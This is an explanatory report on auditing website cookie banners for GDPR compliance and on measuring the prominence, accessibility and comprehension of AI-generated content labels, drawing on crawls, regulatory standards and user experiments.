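Audits of AI labels stay small because people have to judge whether each post needed a label. Software can check cookie banners (the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking), and one study has covered almost 100,000 websites. Regulators and researchers have audited these banners for more than ten years, long enough to see whether guidance and fines changed anything.

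A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a shopping basket or a login working, while others record what visitors do so that companies can analyse it or target advertisements. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a site must inform visitors and get their consent before it stores any cookie that it doesn't strictly need to provide its service. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Sites use banners to tell visitors about cookies and ask for their consent, which is valid only if visitors know what they are agreeing to.

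The browser lists every cookie a site stores, so software can compare the site's behavior with the claims in its banner. An auditor has no comparable record for a deepfake of unknown origin, and often can't tell whether its label is true.

In the first large audit, in February 2015, privacy regulators inspected 437 sites in eight EU countries by hand. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) reports that 26% of the sites gave no information about cookies and that the regulators judged the information on another 39% too hard to see. The regulators did not check whether the sites obeyed the visitor's choice.

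### How a crawler tests a banner

For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a crawler that can handle banners of any design and ran it on 97,090 sites popular in 15 European countries. The crawler works in five steps.

1. It finds the banner. The crawler looks for page elements on a public list that ad blockers use to hide cookie notices, and for elements that sit on top of the rest of the page. It keeps those with the word "cookie" in a sentence that has a verb, which rules out most footer links such as "cookie policy".
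2. It reads the buttons. A language model, trained on 2,353 button texts that the researchers had labelled by hand, sorts them into accept, reject, close, save, settings and other.
3. It clicks them. The crawler opens the settings pages and tries each option with a clean browser. A button counts as a choice only if clicking it makes the banner disappear.
4. It browses. The crawler opens random pages on the site and scrolls to the bottom, because some cookies appear only then.
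5. It classifies the cookies. Another model estimates each cookie's purpose from features such as its name and expiry date.

The crawler also records the cookies that sites set when a visitor ignores the banner. An ordinary desktop computer handled 300 sites an hour, so the whole crawl would take about two weeks.

The researchers treated a site as tracking its visitors only if at least two of its cookies were for analytics or advertising. Requiring two cookies instead of one raised the precision of this step from 96.6% to 98.7% and lowered its recall from 98.4% to 91.8%. They accepted missing more tracking sites in order to wrongly accuse fewer, which is sensible when the result may embarrass a company.

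### From the banner's design to the site's behaviour

Some earlier crawls looked only at the banner, not at the cookies the site set. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 of the UK's 10,000 most popular sites in September 2019. All used one of the five leading consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made banners. The researchers set three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent through a clear act such as clicking a button, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 80 sites (11.8%) met all three.

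Most sites failed to comply because they did not make rejecting cookies as easy as accepting them. Only 12.6% did, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere. The 11.8% compliance figure is an upper limit for these sites, because the crawler did not check the banner's wording, the colour of its buttons or what happened after a click.

A banner can meet all three conditions and still misreport the visitor's answer. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) tested this on sites that record each answer in a standard format from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, so that advertisers can read it. Bouhoula and colleagues report that Matte's team found 10% of the sites recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything and 5% recorded it after a refusal.

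A site can record a "no" correctly and still track the visitor, so these low figures can make refusal look more reliable than it is. When Bouhoula's team ran their crawler on sites that used the same format, 86% set tracking cookies before any choice and 82% did so after a refusal. The two crawls took place several years apart, and some of the more cautious banner suppliers may have dropped the format in between. Even so, most of the gap is probably because one crawl checked the record and the other checked the cookies.

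Across all the sites, Bouhoula and colleagues found these possible violations:

| Possible violation | Sites tested for it | Share with the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no banner | 64,828 with tracking cookies | 32.0% |
| An accept button but no reject button | 33,431 with an accept button | 56.7% |
| Tracking cookies before any choice | 48,843 with a banner | 73.4% |
| Tracking cookies after the visitor closes the banner | 4,974 with a close button | 77.5% |
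| Tracking cookies after the visitor refuses | 16,231 with a reject button | 65.4% |
| Tracking purposes missing from the banner's opening text | 48,843 with a banner | 26.1% |

Some sites that ignored refusals claimed a "legitimate interest" in tracking, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Only 16% of the sites with a reject button relied on it, however, and a task force of European privacy regulators has rejected legitimate interest as a basis for cookies.

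The most popular sites were more likely than the least popular to show a cookie banner, but also more likely to ignore refusals. Among the 1,000 most visited sites in each country, 24% of those with tracking cookies had no banner, compared with 56% in the least popular band. Among sites with a reject button, 70% of the most visited ignored refusals, compared with 57% in the least popular band. An audit that looked only at banners would have ranked the popular sites as more compliant.

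Later papers give different figures for the study's headline result, the share of sites with at least one violation. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) gives 72.2%, while *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) gives 90.2%. The original paper reports 72.2% of the 85,443 sites that the crawler visited successfully.

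The higher figure may come from an earlier version of the analysis. ACELG's *Control your cookies* (2024), a University of Amsterdam web page about the research, put the share at "around 90 percent" five months before the paper appeared. The figure may also leave out the roughly 15,900 sites that had neither a banner nor tracking cookies and so could hardly have broken any of the rules in the table. Without them, the rate rises from 72% to about 89%. Neither explanation is certain, but the calculation shows how much a violation rate depends on whether it includes sites the rule does not apply to.

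### Withdrawing consent and newer tricks

The GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Between March and June 2024, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues tried to withdraw consent on the world's 200 most popular domains, of which 158 displayed a web page (*Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, 2024). They searched by hand because sites put the option in too many different places for software to find reliably. On 32 sites, visitors had to withdraw consent outside the site's own settings, usually by clearing cookies in the browser, and three of these sites told them to send an email.

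Visitors could withdraw consent within the site itself on 120 sites, but 69 of those (57.5%) still had advertising or analytics cookies afterwards. A leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone still reads it, so the researchers also checked which outside companies the sites had told about the withdrawal. On 101 of 136 sites that used the IAB format, at least one company that had received the visitor's consent did not receive the withdrawal. On 45 of these sites, no company received it. Some sites may have sent the withdrawal directly between servers, which a crawler can't observe, so the true number of failures may be lower.

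Someone who accepts cookies and later withdraws consent may therefore see the setting change on the screen, with no way of knowing that an advertising company's record still shows consent.

In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) describe UMBRA, a tool that looks for 19 manipulative or unclear features of banners. They ran it on 14,000 sites between January and October 2025 and found 838 banners in their EU sample. Refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of them, 44% of the sites set cookies before consent, and 23% kept setting them after a refusal. The 23% is not directly comparable with Bouhoula's 65.4%, because its denominator includes banners with no reject button.

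There are other reasons to be cautious about UMBRA's results. The paper gives 275 of 838 as 57%, but the correct figure is 33%. It also reports that no banner in any region highlighted the accept button or hid the reject option behind a "more options" link, although other crawls found such designs on many sites. Those zeros could reflect a real improvement or a detector that no longer works. The paper also found that 99% of the EU banners lacked a plain definition of cookies. Singh and colleagues count this as a fault, although they acknowledge that the law doesn't always require a definition. Including that test in an overall violation rate would make nearly every site in Europe fail.

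Clarke and Mehrnezhad, who mainly studied access for blind users, ran their crawl from the UK in May 2026. Of 1,058 sites with a banner, 33% offered no direct way to refuse and another 17% made the reject option less prominent. They also count the 49% of sites without a banner as violators, but a site that sets no tracking cookies doesn't need one. In Bouhoula's crawl, only 57% of the sites without a banner had tracking cookies. The missing hiring audits in New York pose the same problem, but with cookies a crawler can check whether the rule applied.

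A crawler's rules can also become outdated when the law changes. Since February 2026, the UK has let sites set some low-risk cookies without consent, including those that measure how people use a service in order to improve it, if the site informs visitors and lets them opt out. A crawler that still treats every analytics cookie as needing consent would report some lawful UK sites as violators.

### Correcting a count for the tool's mistakes

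A crawler's raw count includes false alarms and leaves out the cases the crawler missed. An auditor who knows the tool's precision and recall can correct for both with a short calculation.

Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found 164 whose banners lacked a required reject button. The crawler had flagged 107 of these, a recall of 65.2%. It had also wrongly flagged 10 other sites, giving a precision of 91.5%.

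Suppose the same crawler flags 1,000 sites in a new crawl. At 91.5% precision, about 915 of the flags are right, and at 65.2% recall, those 915 are about two-thirds of the real cases. The estimated total is the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by recall, which is 1,000 × 0.915 ÷ 0.652, or about 1,403. A regulator that reported the raw count would understate the total by more than a quarter.

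The estimate is uncertain because the hand check included 164 real cases. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 58% to 72%, which puts the total between roughly 1,270 and 1,590. The estimate also assumes that the tool is as accurate on the new sites as on the 500 the researchers checked.

The same formula can give badly wrong results when applied to a rate. The crawler detected ignored refusals with 90.7% precision and 62.8% recall, so correcting the 65.4% for both would suggest that 94% of sites with a reject button ignore refusals. But many of the cases it missed were probably on sites where it never found the banner or the button, which are not among the 16,231. Correcting only for false alarms gives 59%, a safer minimum.

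Software that detects AI-generated images or text needs the same correction. None of these calculations proves that a particular site broke the law. Bouhoula and colleagues say a person must confirm each violation before a regulator can impose a fine.

### What regulators changed

To measure progress, Dimova and colleagues ran a version of Bouhoula's crawler on copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries, using two web archives and 25 points in time between September 2018 and September 2024. The crawler found a banner on 2,479 of the sites throughout this period. Among those, the number offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) to 760 (30.66%).

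The method found only about half of the banners that people found by hand, partly because archives often lack the code that loads a banner. Nobody tested how well the crawler recognises buttons on archived pages from 2018. The study also counts a reject option anywhere in the banner, even behind a settings link, and some regulators consider that placement unlawful. These problems make the measured levels, including the 30.66%, uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

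Sites improved most in countries with active privacy regulators. Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a reject option correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance on cookies and at 0.42 with the number of enforcement cases (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). These correlations don't establish that regulators caused the improvement, because countries with active regulators may also have more privacy-conscious companies. In Slovakia, 43% of banners had a reject option in 2024, even though the researchers found no guidance or enforcement cases there.

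Timing gives somewhat better evidence. On 31 December 2021, the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and also fined Facebook, because both made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French sites were compliant by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendations in 2020 or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. In France, at least, companies seem to have responded more to the fines than to the recommendations. But the French sample had only 81 sites with a banner throughout, so each increase may represent a handful of sites, and one of the researchers works at CNIL.

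The fines also affected banners outside France. Google changed its banner across the EU, and sites in many countries added reject buttons during 2022. The privacy group noyb, which cannot impose fines, also got some banners changed. In May 2021 it sent complaints to 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier, and by August 42% of the problems or sites it was tracking had been fixed. The share of OneTrust banners in Dimova's data with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

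Most of this pressure was about the reject button, which anyone can see. There is much less evidence that sites got better at honoring refusals. Bouhoula and colleagues compared their results for one supplier, Cookiebot, with a crawl from about two years earlier and found that the share of sites ignoring refusals had fallen from 66% to 55%. A regulator that checked only for reject buttons would have recorded a great success, even though more than half of the Cookiebot sites with such a button still tracked people who clicked it.

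### How design changes what people choose

Crawls show what a banner looks like but not how people respond to it. Nouwens and colleagues measured people's responses with a browser extension that showed pop-ups to 40 people in the United States during their normal browsing. Each person answered 32 pop-ups across eight designs, for a total of 1,280 responses.

Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 percentage points in one type of pop-up and 23 in another. Participants could still refuse by clicking "more options", but they stayed on the first page in 93% of cases. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered consent by 9 to 20 points. Blocking the page with the pop-up did not change the answers people gave, but they ignored the non-blocking version almost four times as often.

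The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many were recruited through a computer science mailing list. The researchers had also emailed them an explanation of how the pop-ups worked. Ordinary visitors would probably find a hidden reject option even less often.

Utz and colleagues (2019) found a much larger effect in another experiment, which Nouwens and colleagues summarise. When visitors had to tick the options themselves, 0.16% accepted tracking, and when the options were already ticked, 83.55% did. Visitors' views on privacy can't have differed that much between the two designs, so most people evidently accepted the default settings.

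Consent rates are a poor measure of what people want or know. In 2018 the banner supplier Quantcast announced that more than 90% of users had consented, in a sample of a billion. Those users may have been happy to be tracked, wanted the pop-up to disappear, or been unable to find another button. The same caution applies to AI labels. If fewer people share a video after a platform adds a large warning, they may have understood that the video was synthetic, or the warning may have got in the way.

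### Whether people understood

The crawls did not survey visitors, and the two experiments mainly recorded clicks, so neither can establish whether better banners improved understanding. At the end, Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings, and 25 of the 40 said that it did not fully match. Some felt that the pop-up had "forced them to accept", although they could have refused on the second page. Others had feared that a site would stop working if they refused. These answers suggest that some people misunderstood their options, but the survey covered preferences and did not test knowledge.

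Habib and colleagues came closer to testing objective understanding. According to Kancherla and colleagues, Habib's team found that people were more likely to identify a correct way to withdraw consent when a site had a permanent cookie icon on the screen than when it put a link at the bottom of the page. Only eight of the 158 sites in Kancherla's study had such an icon. Kelley and colleagues (2009) tested privacy policies instead of banners, and found that a standardised table modelled on food labels helped people find information faster and more accurately. Both results suggest that design can improve understanding, but they don't show that the banners of 2024 informed people better than those of 2018.

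Official reviews have relied on weaker measures. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, point out that the European Commission declared the GDPR an overall success after two years based on a survey of public awareness and counts of authorities' actions. Awareness of the GDPR doesn't show that people know what happens when they click "accept".

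A site can also give visitors far more information than they could use. The sites in Nouwens's crawl that listed their outside companies named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions together averaged almost 8,000 words per site, or about half an hour of reading.

Researchers could easily test comprehension by showing randomly assigned groups different banners and asking each person whether the site will still track them for advertising after they click "reject all". Most people would presumably say no, as the banner states, but they would be wrong if the site ignores refusals. A clearer banner on such a site would mislead more people, so an auditor has to check that a disclosure is true before counting comprehension of it as a success.

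### Plans to change the EU rules

The European Commission proposed new cookie rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Article 88b would let people accept or refuse cookies through an automatic signal, for instance from their browser, instead of answering each site separately. The package was still a proposal when Dimova and colleagues discussed it in 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law. Dimova and colleagues support a mandatory signal because it would leave less room for manipulative banners and make regulators' work easier.

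Browsers can already send privacy signals, such as Global Privacy Control, to every site they visit, but *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, notes that few sites have adopted them. It also reports that in online advertising, sites often contact outside companies even after a visitor opts out, attach a note of the opt-out, and rely on those companies to discard the data. A browser signal would not change that unless the law also bound the companies that receive it.

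A common signal would make audits much simpler. The crawler could send a refusal and record the cookies without finding a banner or interpreting its buttons, the steps that cause many of its errors. Visitors would have to understand one browser setting instead of hundreds of banners, and researchers could test directly whether they understood it.

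## Measuring how prominent a disclosure is

A crawler can find a cookie banner or an AI label in a page's code, but that doesn't show that a visitor would see it. To find out whether people can perceive a disclosure, an auditor has to measure how it appears on the screen. A screen recording is enough for most of these measurements.

### Seven measurements of one label

Suppose an insurance company posts the flood video as an advertisement. The video lasts 30 seconds and is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. For the first two seconds, the company has put the words "AI-generated" in the picture itself, in the bottom right corner. The letters are white, 54 pixels high and 60% opaque.

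| Quantity | How to measure it | Result for this label |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Label's width times height, divided by the picture's | 384 × 54 pixels, or 1% of the picture |
| Text height | Height of the letters, divided by the picture's shortest side | 5%, or about 3.3 mm on a phone screen 65 mm wide |
| Contrast ratio | Brightness of the letters against what is behind them | 1.7:1 over pale floodwater, 6.3:1 over a dark wall |
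| Position | Where the label sits, and whether anything covers it | Bottom right, where video apps often put their own buttons and captions |
| Time on screen | Seconds, and share of the running time | 2 seconds, or 7% |
| Taps | Steps needed to reach the label | None |
| Persistence | Whether the label survives downloading, cropping and cutting | Survives a download, but not the loss of the first two seconds or the bottom 5% of the frame |

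The usual formula for contrast comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Luminance is 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light. Image files don't store these amounts directly, so the auditor first converts each stored value *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, using ((*c* + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4, or *c* ÷ 12.92 for very dark values. The ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white.

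In the flood video, the pale water has a luminance of 0.40 and the letters over it have 0.72, so the ratio is 0.77 ÷ 0.45, or 1.7. The minimum under the guidelines is 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text. The label fails both tests over the water, though it passes them over the wall. Because a video's background keeps changing, an auditor should calculate the ratio frame by frame and report the lowest value.

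Text height also depends on how people watch. If the company had made the video in landscape format, the letters would still be 5% of the shortest side. But on a phone held upright, the picture would shrink to fit the screen, and the letters would be only 1.8 mm high.

The seven results don't combine well into a single prominence score, because a good result on one measure can't make up for a very bad result on another. If nobody can read a label against the water, it doesn't help that the label appears without any taps.

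Most of these quantities have equivalents in spoken disclosures. Contrast corresponds to loudness relative to the background, which engineers express in decibels as 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio of the two amplitudes. A disclaimer with half the amplitude of the music behind it is about 6 decibels quieter than the music. Text height corresponds to speaking rate, because rushed speech is hard to follow, just as small print is hard to read. Position, duration and persistence apply to speech unchanged.

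### What the legal standards require

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long required "clear and conspicuous" disclosures in advertising, such as when a company pays someone to praise its product. The standard isn't specific to AI. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, define such a disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A visual disclosure should stand out through its size, contrast, location and time on screen, and a spoken one through its volume, speed and cadence, but the Guides give no figure for any of these. On social media and other interactive services, the disclosure should be "unavoidable", which rules out a label that takes two taps to reach.

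China sets minimums for the size and duration of AI labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard that accompanies the country's labelling measures. On an image or video, the label text's height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, and the text must sit at an edge or corner. A video must show the label from its starting frame, for at least two seconds at normal speed. The wording must mention AI and either generation or synthesis.

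For audio, the Chinese standard accepts either a spoken label or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is "AI" in Morse code. The spoken label must be at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute, so a six-character phrase takes between two and three seconds.

India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required labels covering at least 10% of the surface of visual content, or a disclaimer during the first 10% of an audio recording, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. The final rules dropped the percentage and require such content to be "clearly and prominently labelled". The government issued them on 10 February 2026, according to *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) by the industry body DSCI.

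The EU's voluntary code, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), sets no minimum size either. Signatories must use the capital letters "AI" as the main visual element of a label, which may vary in size, colour and style as long as people can read and recognise it. People must be able to recognise the label immediately, without any action or "sustained attention", by the time they first see the content. It must stay up long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions and remain visible against any background. Videos must show it at the beginning, after any interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. Audio deepfakes must open with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language.

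| Standard | Size | Time and place | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, "clear and conspicuous" | No figure; difficult to miss | Unavoidable in interactive media | Volume, speed and cadence that ordinary consumers can follow |
| China, mandatory standard | Text at least 5% of the shortest side | Edge or corner, from the starting frame, at least 2 seconds | Spoken label or Morse rhythm, at the start, middle or end |
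| India, draft of October 2025 | At least 10% of the surface | No figure for time | Within the first 10% of the recording |
| India, final rules of February 2026 | No figure; clear and prominent | No figure | No fixed percentage |
| EU code | No figure; readable and recognisable | At first exposure, with no action needed, and repeated in video | Spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders where appropriate |

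### Fixed sizes and open standards

The insurance company's label meets every numerical requirement in the Chinese standard. It is 5% of the shortest side and appears in a corner for two seconds, beginning on the starting frame. Its wording also contains both required elements. It would probably fail the EU code, because the letters are hard to see against the floodwater and many viewers would still be looking at the water when the label disappears.

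The Chinese standard requires labels to use a clear and distinguishable font. Labels on text and chat screens must also be in a clear and distinguishable colour, but the rules for images and video don't mention colour, and the standard sets no contrast ratio. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* describes the labels on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as semi-transparent overlays in the corner of the video. How readable they are depends on the footage behind them. An official who found one too faint could cite China's broader *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which define explicit labels as ones that users can clearly perceive.

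Some of the standard's other options make it even easier to comply without informing people. A label on AI-written text can be a superscript "AI" at the end, where readers who stop early never see it. A spoken label can come after the recording ends. Listeners won't understand the Morse rhythm unless they already know what it stands for. The EU code also allows a signature sound in place of a spoken disclaimer, but only if the company runs an information campaign or repeatedly explains the sound.

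Fixed size requirements can also be excessive. India's draft would have required a label ten times as large as the insurer's, equivalent to a band 192 pixels high across the full width of the picture. That would be hard to miss, but it would also cover a tenth of every product photograph and artwork. The draft audio rule was ambiguous. For an hour-long podcast, it could mean either that the disclaimer had to last six minutes or that it could start almost six minutes in.

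The main advantage of fixed sizes is that anyone can check them. Software can measure the height of a label on a million images, and two inspectors with the same file will get the same answer. A standard such as "clearly and prominently" specifies no measurement, so inspectors may disagree about the same label, and a company that wants to do as little as possible can spend years disputing what the standard requires.

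A rule could set minimum values for size, contrast and duration and also impose a general duty to make the label noticeable. An authority could easily identify the worst labels by checking them against the minimums, and the general duty would cover a label that met them all but sat under the app's buttons. Companies might still treat the minimums as the target, as McBarnet's research on creative compliance suggests, so the authority would have to enforce the general duty occasionally for it to affect what they do.

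Using an official icon doesn't guarantee that a disclosure is prominent. The European Commission's free icon comes in versions that add the word "generated" or "modified" to the letters "AI". A deployer can shrink it to a few pixels and place it where an overlay hides it. According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the Commission says that using the icon does not by itself prove compliance.

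### What platforms show

Platforms differ most on the simplest measure, the number of taps needed to see the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether each AI label they collected was directly visible or appeared only in the post description. All the labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. Multiplying each platform's figure by the share of its posts that have a label gives the share of posts that a viewer could recognise as labelled without tapping.

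| Platform | Posts with any AI label | Labels directly visible | Posts with a directly visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 60% | about 20% |
| TikTok | 21% | 100% | 21% |
| YouTube | 12% | 82% | about 10% |
| X | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Instagram had far more labels than TikTok in this collection, but the share of posts with a label that viewers could see immediately was about the same on both platforms. Instagram itself adds one of its hidden labels, "Likely made with AI". In those cases it has evidently concluded that a post is probably AI-made, but it puts the label where few viewers will look.

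Instagram's website displayed no AI labels when Stanusch and colleagues audited it in June 2025, but it displayed them by August 2026. Meta said in 2025 that it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited.

TikTok's 100% covers only its official labels. The platform also lets creators disclose AI use in a caption, and Stanusch and colleagues found such disclosures deep in lists of hashtags that viewers had to expand. "Directly visible" means only that viewers don't have to tap to see the label, so a faint label counts the same as a bold one.

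*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google added a panel called "How this ad was made" to the menu on its advertisements. The panel appears only when an advertisement contains AI-made or AI-edited material. An advertiser in the EU could not rely on the panel alone to disclose a deepfake, because viewers have to open the menu to see it.

### Whether prominent labels get noticed

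The measurements above describe the label, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether those measurements predict what people notice. They often use an eye tracker, a camera that records where a person looks on the screen. They mark the area of the disclosure and count how many people look at it.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tracked the eyes of 60 people reading a sponsored article, which is an advertisement that resembles a news story. The disclosure appeared at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. About 90% of readers looked at it when it was in the middle, 60% when it was at the bottom and only 40% when it was at the top. Each group had about 20 readers, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, but the intervals for the middle (roughly 70% to 97%) and the top (roughly 22% to 61%) don't overlap.

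Readers probably skipped the disclosure at the top of the page on their way to the story, but came across the one in the middle as they read. The top seems the most prominent position, and a rule about first exposure would lead most companies to put a label there. But an auditor who scored earlier labels higher would have ranked these three mostly in the wrong order.

People can also look at a disclosure without understanding it. In a separate experiment with 242 people, Wojdynski and Evans found that fewer than one in ten recognised the sponsored article as advertising.

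These results may not carry over to a video feed, where the picture moves and people often leave within seconds. The EU code's evidence on AI labels comes from user tests of the official icon in several member states. All the designs scored well for noticeability, but those with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better than those without. The code nevertheless requires only the letters "AI" and encourages signatories to add such a word. It doesn't report what share of people noticed each design or how many people were tested. People answering a survey about icons are also more likely to spot one than people scrolling through a feed at home.

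A more realistic test would show people an ordinary-looking feed without mentioning labels, randomly vary the label's size or position, and record who looks at the label. It would need more participants than the sponsored-article study. Researchers would need just under 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 40% of one group and 60% of the other noticed the label.

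### Notices that people stop seeing

In most experiments, each person sees a label once or a few times, but regular users of social media may see the same one thousands of times. People respond less to something they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation, so a label can become less noticeable even if its size, contrast and position stay the same.

Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation to computer security warnings in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment that followed, people installing apps on their own phones became much less likely to heed warnings about the apps' access to their data. The decline was considerably smaller among people whose warnings changed in appearance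 each time.

Viewers may learn to ignore AI labels more easily than security warnings, because the labels don't interrupt anything and ignoring one usually has no immediate consequence. The labels are also becoming common. Rijsbosch and colleagues found them on 19% of the Instagram posts from searches for subjects such as "war" and "police", and on 74% of those from searches for AI-related terms. Each label on an obviously unrealistic cartoon gives viewers another reason to ignore labels, including any on a fake explosion.

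Varying how a warning looks worked for security warnings, but it conflicts with the EU's approach. The code promotes a uniform icon so that people learn to recognise it, while Vance's results suggest that a notice is easier to tune out if it always looks the same. A possible compromise is to keep the letters "AI" constant and vary their surroundings, for example by adding a brief animation on content that could do serious harm. Another option is to label less content, which would help people notice the remaining labels but leave more AI content unmarked.

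An auditor can measure habituation only by following the same people over time. A platform could easily compare how often users open the explanation behind a label in their first and tenth weeks, although some may stop opening it because they have learned what it says.

### People who cannot see the label

The visual measurements all depend on the viewer being able to see the screen. Many people who are blind or have low vision use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud one item at a time, so the order of items in the page's code matters more to them than where those items appear on the screen.

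In the largest study of its kind, Clarke and Mehrnezhad measured how cookie notices reach people who use screen readers. They wrote an extension for NVDA, a widely used free screen reader, that saved a transcript of everything NVDA would read aloud. They ran it on the 2,061 websites their crawler could load, 1,058 of which had a cookie notice.

The screen reader could read 95% of the notices, but it reached only 39% of them within the first 30 words, and only 37% had a heading to identify them. When it did read a notice, it read a median of 165 words first, which takes about 50 seconds at 200 words a minute. The mean was 455 words, because some sites put the notice near the end of a long page. Someone who found what they wanted before reaching the notice would not learn that the site had asked for consent.

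How prominent a notice looked was a poor guide to when the screen reader announced it. The screen reader promptly read 45% of notices in the middle of the screen but only 34% of those across the top, the lowest share of the four common positions. Whether a notice's design complied with UK privacy law, as the researchers interpreted it, made almost no difference. The screen reader promptly read 39% of the compliant notices and 40% of the others.

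The study was entirely automated, covered one screen reader on desktop computers and involved no blind participants. Experienced users often jump between headings instead of listening from the top, which would help them find a notice that has a heading, but most of these notices did not have one.

It can be hard to make an AI label both accessible and persistent. The insurer's label is part of the picture, so it remains when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, but it contains no text that a screen reader can read. Screen readers can read a label that the platform displays as text beside the video, but the downloaded file doesn't include that label. Under the EU code, signatories should embed the label in the content or use an equivalent overlay, and also make it detectable by assistive technology. That may require both kinds of label. The code's suggestions for audio are a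 visual label wherever there is a screen, and a vibration before playback for people who can't hear the disclaimer.

Auditors could apply Clarke and Mehrnezhad's measure to AI labels by counting the words a screen reader speaks before it reaches the label. The insurer's advertisement would have no count, because the screen reader would never reach the label.

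## Experiments on whether people notice and understand AI labels

Finding out what people learn from a label takes an experiment, because measuring its size and contrast can only show that they are able to read it. Researchers usually show the same posts to randomly assigned groups, with a label for some groups and without it for others, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers is probably due to the label.

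The question researchers ask affects what a difference between viewers with and without a label means. Suppose an AI-made video shows a flooded street in a town that did flood last night. A viewer can correctly believe both that the town flooded and that no camera recorded the scene. If researchers asked only "Was there a flood?", viewers with and without the label would give the same answer, and the label would seem to have failed even if everyone who saw it had learned that the video was synthetic.

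### Six outcomes

An experiment can measure at least six outcomes, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | How to test it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Let people scroll normally, then ask which posts had a label | They remember the labels that were there and no others |
| Interpreting the words | Ask which items the label would apply to, such as an AI-made picture or a real photo with a false caption | They choose the AI-made picture |
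| Telling AI items from others | Mix AI-made and genuine items and ask which are which | They catch most AI items and accuse few genuine ones |
| Judging unlabelled items | Label only some of the AI items and ask about the rest | They remain suitably unsure |
| Believing the claim | Ask whether the event happened, using both true and false claims | They believe fewer false claims and as many true ones |
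| Sharing | Record what people share, or ask what they would share | Depends on what the label is for |

Most of the experiments below tested how labels affect what people believe and share. Few tested whether people notice a label on their own, because the researchers usually put it where participants could hardly miss it.

### Why "did you understand?" is a poor question

The simplest way to test a label is to ask people whether it worked, but *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) shows that their answers can be misleading. Researchers at the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, inserted two AI-generated posts into a copy of each participant's own Facebook feed. Some participants saw the posts with no label, some with a small disclaimer, and some behind a full-screen warning that they had to click away. All participants, including those who saw no label, then rated how effectively the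 labelling had informed them that the content was AI-generated.

Among people who saw the small disclaimer, 39% called it effective, the same share as among people who had seen no label. Without the unlabelled group, that figure would have looked like a modest success. The full-screen warning scored 60%, so such ratings can detect a large difference between designs, but they can't show how many people a label informed.

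People also report labeling errors that didn't occur. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed one group posts in which every AI image had a label and no photograph did. Afterwards, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled as AI. Being asked about such errors may have prompted these answers.

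More information can also make people feel better informed. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants rated more detailed labels as more transparent, but a person could give that rating without knowing how the picture was made.

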